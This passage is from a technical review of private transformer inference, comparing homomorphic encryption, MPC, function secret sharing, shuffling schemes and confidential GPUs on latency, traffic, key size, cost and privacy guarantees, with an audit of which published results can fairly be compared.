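The number of rounds can be checked in the same way. *FuseFSS* projects SIGMA's online time at 3.99 seconds with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds and 1 GB per second, and at 11.12 seconds with 4 milliseconds and 400 MB per second. The lower bandwidth explains 1.6 of the extra 7.1 seconds. Dividing the remaining 5.5 seconds by the extra 3.5 milliseconds of delay gives about 1,600 rounds, whereas Huang and colleagues' times imply 450 for the same system. The two papers may count messages differently or measure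 different versions of SIGMA. A projection for a network with long delays could be wrong by a factor of three or more if it used the wrong count.

Hybrid schemes that combine HE and MPC may need more communication than either column in Huang and colleagues' table suggests. Huang and colleagues expected hybrids to fall between the two but did not test any. According to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues, the hybrid scheme BOLT uses 10,509 rounds and 59.61 GB for a single inference. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, the rounds alone would take 14 minutes. BOLT has no dealer, so the user and the owner have to do the preparation themselves.

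### Batches and the wait for an answer

A server can process many queries together. The messages get larger, but the number of rounds stays the same, so the queries share the waiting time. On the fast WAN, Huang and colleagues found that a batch of 128 raised the throughput of conversion-based MPC on BERT-Base 51-fold. The average time per query was 3.4 seconds, compared with 182 seconds for a query run alone.

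That average is the amortised latency. The whole batch takes 128 × 3.4 seconds, or more than seven minutes, and all 128 users wait that long. The average matters to a hospital working through an archive overnight, but a doctor with one urgent record would be better off with the 182 seconds.

Batching also changes which scheme is fastest. On the slow WAN with preparation included, HE is fastest for a single query. In batches of 128, conversion-based MPC averages about 59 seconds per query, less than half of HE's time, though the whole batch takes about two hours. FSS gains less from batching because it has fewer rounds for queries to share, and its key material still grows with every query. Huang and colleagues ran HE one query at a time because even a single query strained the GPU's memory.

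HE papers also report amortised times. Zhang and colleagues give an amortised time of 51.84 seconds for NEXUS to produce one token with Llama 3 8B from an eight-token prompt on four A100 GPUs. They ran 32 queries together and divided the total time by 32, so every user in the batch waited about 28 minutes for that token. Each further token would need another run.

Das and colleagues list 52 seconds per query in a batch of 32 and about 28 minutes for a single query. The 28 minutes is 52 seconds times 32, which assumes that a single query takes as long as the whole batch, so it is an upper limit. The prompt's 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 activations fill one NEXUS ciphertext, so the server has to bootstrap separately for each query in the batch, and a single query would avoid most of that work. Batching saves time mainly in the matrix multiplications, where all the queries share the preparation. A single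 query should take between 52 seconds and 28 minutes, but the published figures don't show where in that range.

This uncertainty may extend to the benchmark above. Zhang and colleagues report 37.34 seconds for BERT-Base on four GPUs, again averaged over 32 queries. Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds on one GPU, which is almost exactly four times as long. The match may be a coincidence, since Huang and colleagues say only that they scaled up the largest layer. But if they derived their estimate from the published average, HE could take considerably longer for a single query than the table shows.

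### Work done before the query arrives

Papers on FSS usually report only the online phase, assuming the dealer has already made the keys and sent them to the servers. This is reasonable if queries are rare and predictable. For BERT-Base, though, each query uses up about 17 GB of keys, which take over four minutes to send at 70 MB per second. Running all day, such a connection could supply keys for about 350 queries, and the servers would have to wait for more keys after that, however fast their online phase was.

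Huang and colleagues simulated this with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the slow WAN. They sent 200 jobs of 128 images each, ten seconds apart on average. The jobs needed about 3.8 terabytes of keys in total. When the servers could not store enough keys in advance, jobs waited more than 300 seconds. Throughput fell from about 6 images per second with stored keys to 0.4 without them.

Shrinking the keys can therefore help more than speeding up the online phase. *FuseFSS* cuts SIGMA's online time for BERT-Base from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds and its keys from 18.1 to 13.7 GB. On the slow WAN, the smaller keys would save about 63 seconds per query, over a hundred times the half-second saved in online computing.

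Key size also grows with model size. Das and colleagues put SIGMA's keys at 255 to 419 GB per query for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Sending 419 GB at 70 MB per second would take 100 minutes.

HE also has large keys, but the user can reuse them. Uploading AR-HE's 20 GiB of evaluation keys would take about five minutes at 70 MB per second, or about a third of a second per query over a thousand queries. FSS keys add the same four minutes to every query.

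Preparation time is easy to overlook because papers differ in what they count. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 42 report end-to-end costs, 11 report only the online phase, and 9 report only offline or narrower costs. Even end-to-end figures may omit some costs. *EncFormer*'s latency includes every step, but its communication column omits the traffic for switching between HE and MPC, which would add about 10%.

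### Longer records and faster hardware

All the times so far are for short inputs, and a patient's record may be much longer than 128 tokens. Attention scores every token against every other, so four times as many tokens produce 16 times as many scores. The work in other parts of the model grows only in proportion to the length. In *FuseFSS*'s tests, going from 128 to 512 tokens raised SIGMA's online traffic for BERT-Base from 1.06 to 8.55 GB and its online time from 1.6 to 7.7 seconds.

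Huang and colleagues found that HE slows down most as inputs grow, because computation dominates its running time and the number of encrypted multiplications rises steeply. MPC slows down less, at least up to 512 tokens, because it spends much of its time on round trips, and their number does not grow with input length. The exception is finding the largest score before softmax, which takes more rounds as the row gets longer. This affects conversion-based MPC more than FSS.

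Faster processors help HE most. On the fast WAN, conversion-based MPC spends 97% of its online time waiting for messages, so an infinitely fast GPU would save only about 5 of its 182 seconds. Round-trip time can't fall much either, because light in a fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. When Huang and colleagues projected computing improving up to 100 times more than networks, HE still struggled to match FSS's online phase, but with preparation included, FSS soon became the slowest of the three.

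Cerium, a system for running HE on Nvidia GPUs (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), already achieves some of that improvement. It bootstraps in 7.5 milliseconds, runs BERT-Base in about 8 seconds, and runs Llama 3 8B on a 128-token prompt in 134 seconds. At 8 seconds for BERT-Base, HE would be about as fast as conversion-based MPC on the ordinary LAN and several times faster than FSS's online phase on any of the WANs.

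This is partly because Huang and colleagues had a single, older GPU, while Cerium can spread its work over several newer ones. Huang and colleagues also point out that even with eight B200s, Cerium's throughput on BERT-Base is lower than that of FSS on the fast WAN. The FSS result uses batches of 128 and keys made in advance, so the comparison matters more to a busy service than to a hospital with one record to process.

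### Memory, energy and money

The approaches differ in how much GPU memory and ordinary memory they need. For BERT-Base, Huang and colleagues measured 4 GB of GPU memory and less than 1 GB of ordinary memory for conversion-based MPC. FSS needed 1.8 GB on the GPU and 18.9 GB of ordinary memory, mostly for keys. For HE, they extrapolated that the largest layer alone would need 112 GB of GPU memory. Moving that layer's data in and out of ordinary memory instead could make the multiplication about 30 times slower.

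A service that stores FSS keys on disk also has to read them back. Huang and colleagues calculate that a disk reading 1 GB per second would add 47% to the online time of a single BERT-Base query on the medium WAN, and would cut batched throughput to 12% of the online rate. Several fast disks with a combined speed of about 10 GB per second would remove nearly all of this delay.

The schemes rank differently on energy than on time. HE used the most energy in nearly every setting because it keeps the GPU busy throughout. At the 250 watts Huang and colleagues recorded for heavy GPU work, a 149-second query would use about 10 watt-hours. Conversion-based MPC consistently used the least, although with small models it could waste nearly half its energy on machines idling between messages.

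These totals leave out the energy the network itself uses, because the operator doesn't pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 joules per gigabyte, and at that rate FSS's keys for one BERT-Base query would add about 4 watt-hours. They also calculate their energy figures from typical power readings and running times, so small differences between schemes mean little.

MPC's cost comes mostly from traffic, and HE's from GPU time. Huang and colleagues assume about $0.001 per second for a machine with one GPU and $0.02 per gigabyte sent over a fast dedicated connection. At those prices, HE's 149 seconds cost about $0.15. Traffic alone costs about $0.08 for conversion-based MPC and $0.37 for FSS, nearly all of it for sending keys. A faster connection doesn't lower the traffic charge and can raise the total, since the port for the fastest one costs $0.0236 per second,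 more than 20 times the price of the GPU machine.

Zhang and colleagues assume $0.09 per gigabyte, the price of ordinary downloads from the same cloud provider, Amazon. At that price, the traffic would cost $0.35 for conversion-based MPC and $1.66 for FSS, and HE would become the cheapest of the three. Traffic also accounts for nearly all of the $5.44 per token that they calculate for BOLT, since 59.61 GB at $0.09 comes to $5.36. A company comparing schemes by price should therefore recalculate the traffic cost at its own provider's rate.

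## Which published results can be compared

The hospital can recalculate a time or a price for its own network only if the paper gives the traffic, the rounds and the batch size. It can rank two schemes only if they were measured under similar conditions. Das and colleagues checked how often that happens in 62 papers from 2022 to July 2026, nearly all of which present a complete system for running transformers privately. Of the papers, 24 use MPC, 17 use HE, 19 combine them, and two (STIP and Cascade) use neither.

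Das and colleagues filled in a card for each paper by hand, recording the largest model tested, what the system hides, the adversary, the parties, how far the system changes the model, what the efficiency figures include, and the baseline. They recorded only what a paper stated explicitly and marked the rest as unknown. If a paper made several claims, they used the one highlighted in its abstract or main comparison table.

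Das and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, fill in the same cards from the papers without seeing their entries. The two readings agreed on 70% of the factual entries. After rechecking the disagreements against the papers, Das and colleagues corrected 40 of 992 entries. They describe agreement as strong on the fields that matter most, and it was strong on the cryptographic method (98%) and on what the system hides (94%). But the readings matched on the arrangement of parties for only 39 of the 62 papers, and on how much the system changes the model for only 46. Those two fields cause most of the conflicts between papers.

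### Eight tests for a pair

| Test | A pair passes if both systems |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Hide the same things and leak the same things |
| Threat | Assume the same adversary and the same arrangement of parties |
| Workload | Run the same kind of model on the same kind of task |
| Fidelity | Preserve or approximate the original model to the same degree |
| Cost scope | Count the same phases, such as online only or end to end |
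| Amortisation | Treat batches and input lengths the same way |
| Network | Assume similar bandwidth and delay |
| Reporting | Come with enough figures, such as latency, traffic and rounds |

Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an unknown. A single fail makes the comparison invalid. If no test fails but at least one is unknown, Das and colleagues call the pair descriptive, meaning that a reader can describe the two results side by side but can't certify a ranking. Only a pair that passes all eight tests counts as competitive.

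BOLT and BumbleBee, for example, both combine HE with MPC, run between a user and an owner, and report results for BERT-Base. The BumbleBee paper reports that BumbleBee is three times as fast as BOLT with a tenth of the traffic. The pair passes the tests for privacy, threat, workload, fidelity, cost scope and network. Whether it passes the amortisation test is unknown because the BOLT paper does not state whether its cost is an average over a batch. Whether it passes the reporting test is also unknown because the BumbleBee paper gives rounds only for individual components.

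BumbleBee may still be faster than BOLT despite both gaps. If BOLT's time is a batch average, a single BOLT query would take longer and BumbleBee's lead would grow. BumbleBee's missing round count matters more to the hospital. The hospital can estimate waiting time from the number of rounds for BOLT but not for BumbleBee, so it doesn't know whether BumbleBee would still be faster over a connection between distant cities.

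### One pair in 1,891

The 62 papers form 1,891 pairs. Das and colleagues applied the tests one after another and counted how many pairs were left.

| Tests applied so far | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,891 |
| Workload | 395 |
| Workload and fidelity | 277 |
| Those two, threat, privacy and cost scope | 58 |
| All eight | 1 |

Most pairs of papers conflict outright. Of the 395 pairs with the same workload, 339 fail at least one other test and 55 only lack information. Overall, 1,798 pairs are invalid and 92 are descriptive. Thirty-two of the 62 papers conflict with every other paper. Seven systems, including BumbleBee, NEXUS and EncFormer, have no conflict with about a fifth of the others. Das and colleagues think this is why so many papers use them as baselines.

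In total, 1,422 pairs fail the threat test and 999 fail the fidelity test. Since 55 of the 62 systems assume semi-honest parties, most of the threat conflicts come from differences in how the parties are arranged. The labels may exaggerate these differences. Das and colleagues label 27 systems "two-party" and 16 "client-server", although they describe two-party protocols as running directly between client and server. They must have counted the two labels as different, because otherwise their published counts would allow fewer than 1,400 conflicts, even with every unclear adversary treated as a conflict. So 27 × 16 = 432 of the conflicting pairs match a two-party system with a client-server one, and in some of these the arrangements may differ only in name.

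Relaxing the tests probably doesn't make many more results comparable. Das and colleagues report that relaxing any single test doesn't change the outcome, because the threat and fidelity tests each rule out most pairs on their own. When they counted every unknown as a pass, the number of competitive pairs rose from 1 to 93, still under 5% of pairs. When they dropped 13 papers whose labels they were less sure of, the number stayed at 1.

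They also examined what produced each paper's headline gain over its own baseline. The main cause was a better protocol in 22 papers, a change in the model or workload in 17, weaker assumptions in five, progress on a single component in four, and different hardware or deployment in three. Eleven papers had no dominant cause. Protocol improvements contributed to the gain in 49 papers but were never the only factor.

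The count of zero depends partly on the definition. A gain counts as pure protocol progress only if the system and its baseline pass every other test, including the one on reporting. A gain from changing only the protocol would not qualify if the paper omitted the number of rounds. The second reader also agreed with the first on the main cause for only 37 of the 62 papers. The finding is good evidence that papers do not isolate what their protocols contribute, but it tells us little about the size of that contribution.

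### What the tests leave out

None of the eight tests covers the processor. Park and colleagues compare their 85 seconds to process a prompt with 295 seconds for Cerium. Their run used eight RTX 4090 GPUs, Llama 2 7B, and a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens with only the last 128 encrypted. The Cerium run used eight H100s, which are much more expensive, and Llama 3 8B with 128 tokens. Park and colleagues state these differences, but a table listing only the two times would omit them. Cerium's designers report 134 seconds for Llama 3 8B with 128 tokens. Different GPUs or a later version of the paper may explain the gap, and either way a time quoted from a rival scheme can go out of date.

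Das and colleagues also exclude systems that rely only on trusted hardware, so their audit can't help the hospital choose between HE and a confidential GPU. Some of their tests would suit that comparison poorly anyway, because a confidential GPU needs no communication rounds between layers and differs from HE mainly in who the hospital has to trust.

### The one pair that passed

The surviving pair is NEXUS and Euston, a newer HE system. The pair passes only because Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) re-implemented NEXUS and tested it on the same benchmark as Euston. The two papers still disagree about whether end-to-end time should include work on the user's device. Elsewhere in the audit, Das and colleagues apply a stricter rule that also requires end-to-end rounds and a stated baseline. Only one of the 62 papers reports enough for a clean comparison of latency under that rule, so at least one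 of these two falls short.

A more serious problem is that Euston does not hide the record. The hospital's device turns the record into a matrix A with one row per token, subtracts a random mask R, and sends the owner X = A − R. The owner then has to cancel the mask's effect without learning the mask. For 128 tokens of 768 numbers each, the mask has 98,304 numbers, and encrypting them all would create a lot of traffic. Euston factors the mask instead:

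R = UDH

The hospital encrypts only the 128 numbers in the diagonal matrix D and sends U and H unencrypted. *Breaking Euston* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows that U and H reveal almost everything.

For example, suppose a row is (5, 4, 1, 2) and the mask is 100 in every position, so the owner receives (−95, −96, −99, −98). If the owner knows that the mask is the same in every position, but not that it is 100, it can subtract the average, −97, to get (2, 1, −2, −1). This is the original row minus its average, 3, so only that average stays hidden.

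In Euston, U and H play the part of "the same number everywhere". They fix the pattern of the mask and leave 128 unknown multipliers. The owner computes UᵀXHᵀ, which equals UᵀAHᵀ − D, keeps the diagonal of the result and removes it from X:

X − U · diag(UᵀXHᵀ) · H = A − U · diag(UᵀAHᵀ) · H

The right-hand side no longer contains the mask. The owner is missing only 128 of 98,304 numbers, and the expected relative error is at most 1/√n for rows of n numbers, which is 0.036 for n = 768. On three of the GLUE tests, Zhao and Wang measured errors between 0.035 and 0.037, both with a small mask and with one 200 times larger. The owner needs no extra queries and does not have to break the protocol, because the protocol already sends it X, U and H.

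The step that leaks also cuts Euston's traffic for sending the input by a factor of about 2.8. The only competitive comparison in the audit is therefore between a system that hides the query and one that gives up some privacy for speed. Zhao and Wang published their attack in April 2026, three months before Das and colleagues finished collecting papers, but Euston still passes the privacy test because the test compares what designers claim to hide.

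### Running the systems again

A researcher who doubts that two published times are comparable can run both systems on the same machines. *Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 systems, examines whether earlier results can be reproduced, and re-runs representative systems under standard settings, including wide-area networks. It uses the results to derive guidelines for choosing a protocol in each deployment setting, so it too does not name one best system.

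In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, HE went from slowest to fastest when only the network changed, so a speed ranking may hold only for the network it was measured on. The two sets of SIGMA measurements in the previous section agree on traffic and key size but not on rounds, so published traffic and key sizes seem safer to reuse than round counts.

Re-running a scheme requires working code, which is often missing. *MOAI* handles this reasonably. It copies the GPU times for two rivals, THOR and Powerformer, from the original papers, because those were also measured on a single A100. For NEXUS, it runs the softmax and layer normalisation from the public code. It omits THOR's CPU times because THOR has no public CPU version and its paper gives none. It also explains where each number came from, so readers can judge each one separately.

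FHE Benchmarking, a standing suite run by members of the group that standardises HE, goes further by supplying a test program that entrants may not change. Entrants must run it three times, use settings with at least 128-bit security, name any accelerator they use, and publish instructions for replicating the result. The suite records latency, throughput, memory, storage, traffic and loss of accuracy. For software that uses no accelerator, it recommends one class of Intel server with 96 virtual CPUs, which closes the hardware gap in the audit's tests.

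FHE Benchmarking's inference task is so far much easier than running a language model. According to its *ML Inference Workload*, entrants classify handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, one at a time or in batches of 100 to 10,000. A batch has to reach 90% accuracy, which is easy to meet because a plain linear classifier gets about 92% on these digits without the nonlinear layers that take most of the time in private transformers. The organisers plan to add more models and datasets.

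### Reporting cards

Authors can also make comparison easier by publishing the conditions under which they got each result. Al Badawi and colleagues studied 20 frameworks and found that they differ in how they pack numbers into ciphertexts, how faithfully they run the model, which software and hardware they use, and which metrics they report. They therefore propose a Private LLM Card System for language models under CKKS. Das and colleagues, whose audit also covers MPC and hybrid systems, recommend that authors attach the card used in that audit.

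Authors often have this information but leave it out of the paper. For 43 of the 62 audited papers, neither reading found a statement on whether the cost was amortised, and for 20, neither found which network was used. Filling in a card would take authors little work compared with building the system.

Cards can't make two different experiments comparable, and they are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. A card for Euston would have listed the query as hidden from the owner. A card for CrypTen would have listed the 66 GB it supposedly sends in 865 seconds, without showing whether the two figures are consistent. Someone still has to test the privacy claims by attacking the schemes, and check the arithmetic in the reported results.

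### Rules for a fair table

Das and colleagues' tests determine whether a reader can rank two speeds without further comment. A table with separate columns for privacy and accuracy can be less strict. The fidelity test rejects comparisons between exact and approximate systems, which account for 7 × 40 = 280 of the conflicts, but such systems can share a table if the accuracy column gives the loss for each. They must still match on the conditions that affect efficiency but aren't shown in the table, mainly the model, input length, hardware and network.

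The privacy columns, like the earlier query-privacy entries, should name the party the data is hidden from instead of using a tick. "Hidden from the user" and "hidden from the host" are different guarantees for the company, and a tick makes them look the same. The same cell should include any published attack and the assumption the guarantee depends on, because readers seldom apply a footnote about non-colluding servers to the row they care about.

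Efficiency figures should be compared within one deployment scenario. Das and colleagues suggest several, such as interactive use over a wide-area network, batch analysis, and inference with confidential weights. "Batch analysis" alone is too broad to determine which scheme is most efficient. For batches, Das and colleagues recommend HE, which can pack many queries into a ciphertext, or hybrids whose preparation is spread over many queries. But in Huang and colleagues' batched tests on the slow wide-area network, conversion-based MPC did better, though a GPU large enough to batch HE might reverse that.

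The main time should cover one query from end to end, including preparation, because that is how long the doctor with an urgent record waits. An amortised time can appear beside it with the batch size, and an online-only time with a note of the phase it omits.

| Scheme and criterion | Bare entry | Fair entry |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT, model privacy | ✓ | Hidden from a user who follows the protocol; a cloud provider can read the weights if the owner rents its machines |
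| Euston, query privacy | ✓ | Gao and colleagues claim it against the owner, but Zhao and Wang recover the input to within 4% |
| MPCFormer, accuracy | 75.4 | 75.4 on BERT-Base after retraining, against 79.7 for the original model |
| SIGMA, time | 2.3 s | 24 s with key preparation, 2.3 s without; one 128-token query to BERT-Base on a LAN, one A6000 per party |
| NEXUS, time | 52 s | Not reported for one query; 52 s is the average over a batch of 32 that took 28 minutes; Llama 3 8B, eight-token prompt, four A100s |

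A table should mark NEXUS's time for a single query as unknown. An empty cell looks like a zero or a "no", and the batch average would make NEXUS seem faster than anyone has shown it to be for one query. Estimates need a mark too, like the asterisk on HE's times in the previous section. The hospital can then ask the vendor for the missing number, or measure it, before signing a contract.

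## A comparison table for nine schemes

The table below covers every approach described so far. NEXUS and Euston run the whole model under HE. BumbleBee uses HE and MPC between two parties, PUMA uses MPC among three servers, and SIGMA uses FSS with a dealer. FLUTE encrypts only part of the model. STIP and CENTAUR shuffle the activations. The last row is an ordinary model running on Nvidia B200 GPUs in confidential mode.

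"No" in the host column means that a cloud provider could copy the weights if the model's owner rented the provider's machines. A dash marks a cell left open to avoid guessing. Under every scheme in the table, customers can still use the model's answers to imitate it.

| Scheme | Weights hidden from the user | Weights hidden from the host | Activations hidden | Query hidden | Accuracy against the unprotected model | Time | Main assumption |
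|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Yes, from a semi-honest user | No | Yes | Yes | BERT-Base 0.16–0.40 points lower, Llama 3 8B 0.48–1.51 lower | BERT-Base, 128 tokens, four A100s: 37 s, averaged over a batch of 32, without network time; one query not reported | CKKS is secure and the server is semi-honest |
| Euston | Claimed | No | No, they follow from the recovered query | No, the owner can recover it to within about 4% | – | 8.8 times as fast as NEXUS in its designers' tests | The factored mask hides the query (disproved) |
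| BumbleBee | Yes, from a semi-honest user | No | Yes | Yes | BERT-Base 0–0.75 points lower | BERT-Base, 128 tokens, one query, CPUs, 1 Gbps: 2.6 min | User and owner both follow the protocol |
| PUMA | Yes | Yes, from any single server | Yes, from any single server | Yes, from any single server | No loss to one decimal place on BERT and GPT-2 | Same test as BumbleBee: 2.2 min | No two of the three servers collude |
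| SIGMA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | BERT-Base, one query, GPUs, 1 Gbps: about 4 min with keys (estimate) | The dealer colludes with nobody |
| FLUTE | – | – | Only in the encrypted part | Depends on the unencrypted part | – | –; largest model 70B | The unencrypted part reveals nothing useful |
| STIP | All but the embedding table | Host holds a shuffled copy; later version adds trusted hardware | No, host sees them shuffled | At risk | No loss | Llama 2 7B: 31.7 ms; network and batch – | Nobody can exploit shuffled values |
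| CENTAUR | Yes | Host holds a shuffled copy | No, host sees some of them shuffled | At risk | No loss | Llama 7B, 8-token prompt, one new token, A100s, 20 Gbps: 3.0 s | Nobody can exploit shuffled values, and the host colludes with neither side |
| Confidential B200s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No loss | MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, 32 requests at once: 1.5% lower throughput | The chips work as promised and nobody tampers with the machine |

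### NEXUS and Euston

In NEXUS, the server runs the model on ciphertexts and returns only the highest-scoring token or label. Zhang and colleagues withhold the scores because attackers can use them to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Like the protocols between user and owner, NEXUS multiplies masked inputs by the weights and prepares the correction for the mask before the query arrives, but it reverses the two parties' roles in that preparation. If the weight is 3 and the mask is 12, the company sends its encrypted 3 to the hospital, which computes 3 × 12 = 36, or 4 modulo 16, without seeing the 3. The hospital encrypts the result again under its own key and sends it back. The company then removes its own layer of encryption, which leaves a 4 that only the hospital can decrypt.

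The company has to send its encrypted weights only once per model, but the hospital has to repeat its part of the preparation for every batch because each batch needs a new mask.

The time is the least reliable NEXUS entry in the table. *MOAI* objects that the published figure adds up separate benchmarks and leaves out the time for converting ciphertexts between formats. NEXUS's breakdown supports the first objection, since the times for its 15 operations add up to exactly the published 37.34 seconds. The breakdown also omits the time to send 164 MB of ciphertext, which takes another 13 seconds at 100 Mbps. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) lists 1,125 seconds for BERT-Base, while the published NEXUS paper reports 857 seconds on a CPU. The survey may have used an earlier version of the paper.

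Euston reduces the hospital's preparation work by factoring the mask. Gao and colleagues report that this and related changes cut the user's preparation work by up to 3,100 times compared with NEXUS. Matrix multiplications ran 90 times faster and nonlinear functions 165.7 times faster. The overall speedup was only 8.8 times, probably because bootstrapping, which takes 61% of NEXUS's GPU time, sped up much less.

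The factored mask is also the step that Zhao and Wang broke. Their attack changes two cells in the table because the owner also holds the weights. After recovering the record, the owner can run the model on it to get approximate activations and an approximate answer.

### BumbleBee, PUMA and SIGMA

In earlier protocols that combined HE with MPC, each returned ciphertext had room for thousands of numbers but held only a few useful ones. BumbleBee (Lu et al.) clears the unwanted entries and merges many of these ciphertexts into one. This cut traffic from 30 MB to 5 MB for 128 tokens and a 768 × 768 weight matrix.

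BumbleBee, like NEXUS, approximates activation functions with piecewise polynomials, and it reduces computation by using a rough comparison to choose the piece. This works because neighbouring polynomials have nearly equal values where they meet. For example, an input of −3.98 gets almost the right result from the polynomial meant for inputs below −4.

The unprotected BERT-Base models behind NEXUS and BumbleBee have the same scores on RTE and QNLI, so their losses on these tests can be compared. BumbleBee lost nothing on RTE and 0.10 points on QNLI, less than NEXUS on both. BumbleBee's largest loss was 0.75 points on CoLA, the grammar test. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but BumbleBee's scores do come from running the real protocol instead of a simulation.

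BumbleBee is weakest in the host column, because the model owner computes with its weights unencrypted. It protects the weights only from users who don't tamper with their shares. It is also slow, taking about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B on a 1 Gbps network. Das and colleagues list nearly 14 minutes (832 seconds) for the same model, perhaps from a different network or version. Multiplying by the weight matrices took two thirds of the eight minutes, so nonlinear layers aren't the slowest part of every cryptographic scheme. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* describes a newer hybrid that halves BumbleBee's traffic and, with GPUs, runs 1.8 times as fast.

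PUMA, by Dong and colleagues, splits both the weights and the query among three servers using replicated secret sharing. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, PUMA approximates eˣ in softmax with the same kind of formula as NEXUS, but first subtracts each row's true largest score, whereas NEXUS subtracts a constant.

PUMA's weak point is in the assumption column, since any two of its servers can together read the weights, the query and the answer, but it is slightly faster than BumbleBee. When Lu and colleagues ran both on the same machines, PUMA took 2.2 minutes for BERT-Base and BumbleBee took 2.6. They write that BumbleBee does better on their slower network (400 Mbps with a 4-millisecond delay), but their results show this only for GPT-2. For BERT-Base, PUMA was still faster on that network, taking 4.6 minutes to BumbleBee's 4.9.

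Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built SIGMA, the first complete transformer system based on FSS. The user and the owner run it on GPUs, and a dealer prepares the keys. SIGMA is fast once the keys are in place, but sending them is slow. For BERT-Large, each party needs 45 GB of keys per query, and Lu and colleagues estimate that sending both sets at 1 Gbps would take 12 minutes. The table's four minutes for BERT-Base is also their estimate, while Huang and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds for the online phase on a faster network.

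### FLUTE

Of the cryptographic schemes in the table, FLUTE has the largest model and the weakest guarantee. *FLUTE* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines FSS with partial encryption of the transformer. Das and colleagues record its 70-billion-parameter model but leave it out when they track how far private inference has scaled, because partial encryption gives a weaker guarantee.

The activations column is the weak point. Whoever runs the unencrypted part of the model normally needs its weights and activations. If the owner runs it, the activations may reveal the prompt, as the token-by-token attacks showed. If the user runs it, the owner has given away part of the model. A customer should therefore ask which layers stay unencrypted and who runs them.

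### STIP and CENTAUR

STIP and CENTAUR are both weakest at protecting activations, and this also weakens query privacy. Thomas and colleagues say that their sorting attack broke both schemes, but they did not run it on either system, so the table lists both as "at risk".

Luo and colleagues tried to attack CENTAUR by working out the secret order. The recovered text scored at most 28 out of 100, even when they guided the search with the correct answer. This result gives little reassurance, because the sorting attack does not need the secret order.

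A later version of STIP, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, adds trusted hardware to prevent theft of the weights. They ran it in production for three months on their own 70-billion-parameter model, and it increased latency by 12%. They also report no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is private, because a host could copy the activations and sort them later without leaving any sign.

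The trusted hardware improves STIP's entry in the host column but weakens the case for using STIP. STIP's advantage was that it ran on ordinary machines at nearly full speed. If the company has to trust the hardware anyway, it can run the whole model on a confidential GPU, where the host sees no activations and the slowdown is similar or smaller.

### The confidential GPU

The original model runs inside secure hardware, so no cell in the first six columns is weak, assuming the host can't read that hardware. But a cloud provider with a stolen attestation key, like those that TEE.fail extracted, could make every "yes" in the row false. Asad and Grunseid's 1.5% loss also holds only for patched serving software.

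### The same schemes ranked by ticks

If the table used only ticks, nearly every scheme would have one for model, activation and query privacy, because the designers aim to protect all three. Speed would then decide the ranking. Seven schemes have a time in seconds or minutes that a careless reviewer might use to rank them.

| Place | Scheme | Headline time | What the ranking misses |
|---|---|---|---|
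| 1 | STIP | 31.7 ms | The host may be able to recover the prompt |
| 2 | SIGMA | 2.3 s | Preparing and sending the keys raises it to 24 s on the same network |
| 3 | CENTAUR | 3.0 s | The host may be able to recover the prompt |
| 4 | Euston | 4.2 s | The owner can recover the query, and nobody measured this time |
| 5 | NEXUS | 37 s | The batch of 32 took about 20 minutes |
| 6 | PUMA | 2.2 min | One query on CPUs, with everything counted |
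| 7 | BumbleBee | 2.6 min | One query on CPUs, with everything counted |

Euston's 4.2 seconds is invalid because it comes from dividing NEXUS's 37 seconds by 8.8, a factor that Gao and colleagues got by running their own version of NEXUS.

The ranking puts the three schemes whose designs have been attacked above NEXUS, PUMA and BumbleBee, which have no published break. Whether NEXUS or BumbleBee is faster depends on the network and the processor, and a table with one time per scheme can't show that. NEXUS appears four times as fast in the ranking, but without GPUs it averages 857 seconds per query, while BumbleBee takes 153 seconds for a single query on a local network. Zhang and colleagues report NEXUS as 1.8 times as fast on CPUs, but they used a connection with a tenth of the bandwidth and an 80-millisecond delay.

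The most damaging mistake would be for the company to see a tick for model privacy and install NEXUS, BumbleBee or SIGMA on rented machines, which would expose its weights to the cloud provider.

### Why CENTAUR and PUMA are not comparable

Luo and colleagues compare CENTAUR and PUMA on what looks like the same task, producing one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA-7B over a network with the same bandwidth and delay. CENTAUR takes 3.02 seconds and sends 0.39 GB. They write that PUMA would need about 200 seconds and 1.79 GB. Both schemes involve three semi-honest parties and match the unprotected model's accuracy, so CENTAUR seems to do the same job 66 times faster.

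A single PUMA server learns nothing from its shares, while CENTAUR's cloud platform sees shuffled activations and holds the shuffled weights. CENTAUR is faster largely because it reveals this information. As a pair, PUMA and CENTAUR would fail Das and colleagues' tests for both privacy and threat.

Hardware probably explains part of the gap too. CENTAUR ran on servers with A100 GPUs, while PUMA's published times come from CPUs. When Luo and colleagues ran CENTAUR, PUMA and two other MPC systems on the same machines, CENTAUR was at most about 30 times faster than any of the others, on smaller models.

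PUMA also lets the model's owner secret-share its weights and then go offline, whereas CENTAUR requires the owner to stay online and take part in every layer of every query.

### A hospital and a company need different rows

A hospital that queries a commercial model needs the protections in the query and activations columns to hold against both the model's owner and the host. The hospital doesn't need the weights to be hidden, but the company will insist on hiding them from users. These requirements rule out Euston, STIP and CENTAUR, and also FLUTE unless its unencrypted part can be shown to be harmless.

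If the hospital wants to rely on cryptography alone, it can choose NEXUS or BumbleBee. Zhang and colleagues mention hospital diagnosis as a case where users can tolerate a long wait. With NEXUS, the hospital can upload a night's records and disconnect until the answers are ready. BumbleBee would probably answer a single urgent query sooner, but the hospital's computers would have to work throughout. In Lu and colleagues' tests, each side used a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and 256 GB of memory.

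Both choices assume a small model. The largest model that Das and colleagues found under full cryptographic protection was SIGMA's, with 13 billion parameters. If the hospital wants one of today's large commercial models, confidential GPUs are the only realistic option in the table. It should then ask who can open the server and who has inspected the software that attestation identifies.

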